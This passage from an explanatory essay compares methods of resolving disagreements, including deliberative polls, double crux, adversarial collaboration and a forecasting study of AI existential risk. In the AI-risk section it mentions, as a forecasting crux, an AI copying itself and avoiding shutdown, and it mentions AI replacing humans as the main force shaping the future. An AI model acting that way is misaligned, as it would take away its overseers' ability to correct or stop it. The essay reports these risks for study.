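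Kubin and colleagues studied respect and tolerance, so their results don't show that stories change beliefs. A person can respect an opponent more and still be just as sure that he is wrong. Respect might still help indirectly, by making people believe what their opponents report. If a story about Anna's pupils made Ben trust her more, her report of a favourable trial would shift his view further, even though the story added nothing to the evidence.

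*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2020) reports experiments in which canvassers talked with voters about unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. In the first experiment, canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect. When canvassers and voters also told each other stories without passing judgement, voters became less hostile to unauthorised immigrants and remained so for at least four months. The effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

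This seems to conflict with the experiments on conspiracy theories, where stories without facts did poorly. The results probably differ because whether a government staged an attack is a question of fact, while attitudes to immigrants depend partly on sympathy and values. An AI also has no life experiences of its own to describe. If Ben doubts that the programme works, the trial should matter more to him than a story about one child, but a story might change his mind about whether the money should go to reading rather than music.

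### Bringing people together to discuss

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. It works as follows:

1. Researchers survey a random sample of the public.
2. Participants read a briefing that advisers from opposing sides have checked.
3. They discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and put questions to competing experts.
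4. The researchers repeat the survey.

In September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most, and felt less hostile to each other. A control group answered the same questions without attending.

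The brief online chats described earlier improved people's feelings but barely changed their opinions, so a whole weekend seems to have an effect that a ten-minute chat doesn't. It is hard to tell which part of the weekend was responsible, because participants received balanced information, met their opponents, followed a moderator's rules and knew that researchers were watching.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), by Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports an earlier deliberative poll near New Haven, Connecticut, that separated some of these effects. Half the participants first discussed whether to expand the local airport, and the other half first discussed whether towns should share tax revenue. A survey between the two sessions let the researchers compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had only had the chance to read about it. Discussion changed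 opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, much more than opinions about the airport, which residents already knew well.

This fits the explanation that discussion helps mainly by raising considerations people haven't heard. If so, it should help informed opponents less. But the comparison involves only two issues, and they differed in other ways.

On Change My View, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it, even partly. Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 posts with about 293,000 comments and used an AI model to label the strategies in the replies. A delta was more likely when a reply conceded a point or showed empathy. It was less likely when a reply attacked the poster's assumptions or changed the subject, and slightly less likely when a reply relied on logic and evidence.

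These are correlations, and the causes may run the other way. People close to changing their minds probably receive more concessions, and stubborn posters probably provoke more attacks. Logic and evidence were also the most common strategy on the forum, so the results can't show how people would respond to replies that lacked them. The experiments on conspiracy theories randomly assigned people to conversations, so they are better evidence that facts matter.

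Participants who expected a debate changed their minds as much as others did. This doesn't show that attacks are harmless, because the researchers changed only what participants expected, not what the AI was told to write. Facts and concessions may well work best together. For example, Anna could admit that the trial was short and still show Ben its results.

### Looking for a crux

Two people who have heard each other's facts and arguments need to find out which of them matter. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit organisation in California that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method for this called double crux. A crux is a claim that would change a person's mind about the main question if they changed their mind about the claim. A double crux is one that does this for both sides. Anna and Ben would look for one in four steps:

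1. They state the disagreement precisely enough to test it.
2. Each lists the claims their view depends on and asks, "If I found out I was wrong about this, would I change my mind?"
3. They look for a claim that is on both lists and that they disagree about.
4. They investigate that claim, or look for a further crux beneath it.

Suppose they discover that both would be 95% sure the programme works if the trial in other schools was sound, and 15% sure if it wasn't. Anna's 90% then implies that she is 94% sure the trial was sound, and Ben's 20% implies that he is only 6% sure. In general, when both agree on how much the crux matters:

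gap on the main question = gap on the crux × difference the crux makes

Here, that is 70 = 87.5 × 0.8. They now disagree by almost 88 points about the trial instead of 70 points about the programme, but this is progress if a statistician can check the trial. If checking it is as hard as judging the programme, they only understand better why they disagree.

Answering a question can't be expected to bring two people closer on a disputed claim if they already give each possible answer the same probability. Suppose Anna is 90% confident in the claim, Ben is 20% confident, and both see a 50% chance that test scores will rise this year. If scores rise, Anna would move to 95% and Ben to 30%, a gap of 65 points. If they don't, Anna would move to 85% and Ben to 10%, a gap of 75 points. The expected gap is 70 points, the same as now. Each person's possible future credences, weighted by their probability,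 must average to the present one, so the expected gap can stay the same or grow, but it can't shrink.

Support for double crux comes mainly from the experience of people who use it. It is a sensible way to look for the cause of a disagreement, but nobody has shown in a good experiment that it resolves more disagreements than an ordinary conversation of the same length.

### Opponents who design a test together

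Scientists have a more formal version of this method, called adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe it as a way for opposing scientists to design decisive tests of their theories together. Because both sides agree on the test in advance, neither can easily blame an unwelcome result on a bad method.

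One of the best-known examples concerned money and happiness. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness stops rising once their income reaches about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), they reported that happiness levels off only among the least happy people.

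Kahneman's earlier survey had in effect measured unhappiness. It asked simple questions about the previous day, and so many people gave the happiest answers that it couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth had missed the levelling off because he looked at the average for everyone. They disagreed partly because they had different evidence and partly because they used the word "happiness" for different things, which they found only by working together on the same data.

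Such a clear resolution seems to be unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in these projects. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Few had abandoned their original theory. Some of the complicated answers still described progress, such as learning when each side's theory holds.

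A joint test can also miss the real source of the disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), which comes from an adversarial collaboration about consciousness, points out that rival theories often try to explain different things. An experiment for which they all make predictions may test something peripheral to each. If a theory's prediction fails, its supporters can keep the theory and blame an extra assumption they used to derive the prediction.

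### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 22 informed people for an unusually long exchange. They disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exchange.

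The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or its risks. The 11 "concerned" participants were all such experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (the foundation that funded the project) and other members of the effective altruism community. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing in writing and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

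| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Measured in odds, the concerned participants' median estimate was about 333 times the skeptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. Argument may not have caused all of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

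Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap. One was that the participants hadn't engaged properly or hadn't understood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, since the participants had put in many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well. A reader who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a shorter account of the project, thought less of the summaries. The reader objected that the concerned group's own summary began with the point that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, but the skeptics' version left it out.

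The groups might also have disagreed because they expected different things in the near future. Participants searched for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. In an earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term developments in AI. That would explain why short-term questions narrowed the gap so little, because a question can't be expected to narrow a gap if both sides give it the same probability.

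The groups differed much more about the distant future, particularly about how quickly AI would change it. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the median probability was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics.

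Finally, the two groups had different views of how the world works. Skeptics started by assuming that it usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven others to extinction. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future. Another reader suggested that this last difference may result from the disagreement rather than cause it, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory of why it will happen.

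Different starting assumptions therefore seem to explain this disagreement better than missing facts do. This isn't a clean test, because the project was small, had no control group and selected people who disagreed strongly. The researchers also allow that motives and outlooks that are hard to put into words may contribute. They found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Participants evidently treated other people's opinions as evidence, but eight weeks of hearing their opponents' opinions had hardly changed their own.

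### What later results add

These forecasts are now more than three years old, and some of the assumptions behind them can begin to be checked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions from its earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. One of these was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

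Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same order in forecasts about the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

This favours the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, but it doesn't settle the dispute about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. The skeptics' assumption of slow change also did well in general, since a rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster, although it would have failed badly on the AI tests. So each side has a record that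 supports its starting assumption, and they still have to decide which record is the better guide to an event that has never happened.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whom it can ask the same questions again as events unfold. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the panel's first revisions to a forecast it made in the summer of 2025. Repeated forecasts can show whether shared evidence eventually brings people's views closer together, which eight weeks of argument did not do.

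### Which remedy suits which cause

The table combines these results with evidence from earlier sections on tone, averaging, forecasting skill and motive. Its ratings describe how well each remedy works when the cause is present, not how common the cause is.

| Source of disagreement | Remedy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Facts that answer the person's own reasons | Strong for beliefs that the available evidence contradicts, weaker for informed opponents |
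| Considerations people haven't heard | Balanced briefings and moderated discussion | Moderate, with larger effects on unfamiliar issues |
| Experience that is hard to share | Personal stories | Good for respect, small effects on attitudes, little evidence on factual beliefs |
| Different meanings | Restating the claim without the disputed word, or analysing the same data together | Convincing examples, but no measure of how often it works |
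| Hostility | More receptive language | Good for feelings, weak for beliefs |
| Noise | Averaging several independent estimates | Strong where researchers can check the answers |
| Unequal reasoning skill | Training, and relying on people with good records | Strong for short-term forecasts, weak for distant or unprecedented events |
| Different priors | Finding a crux and waiting for the result | Weak so far, since long discussion moved people little and many cruxes take years to settle |
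| Motivated reasoning | Rewards for accuracy, or tests that both sides accept in advance | Mixed for rewards, and mostly untested for joint tests |
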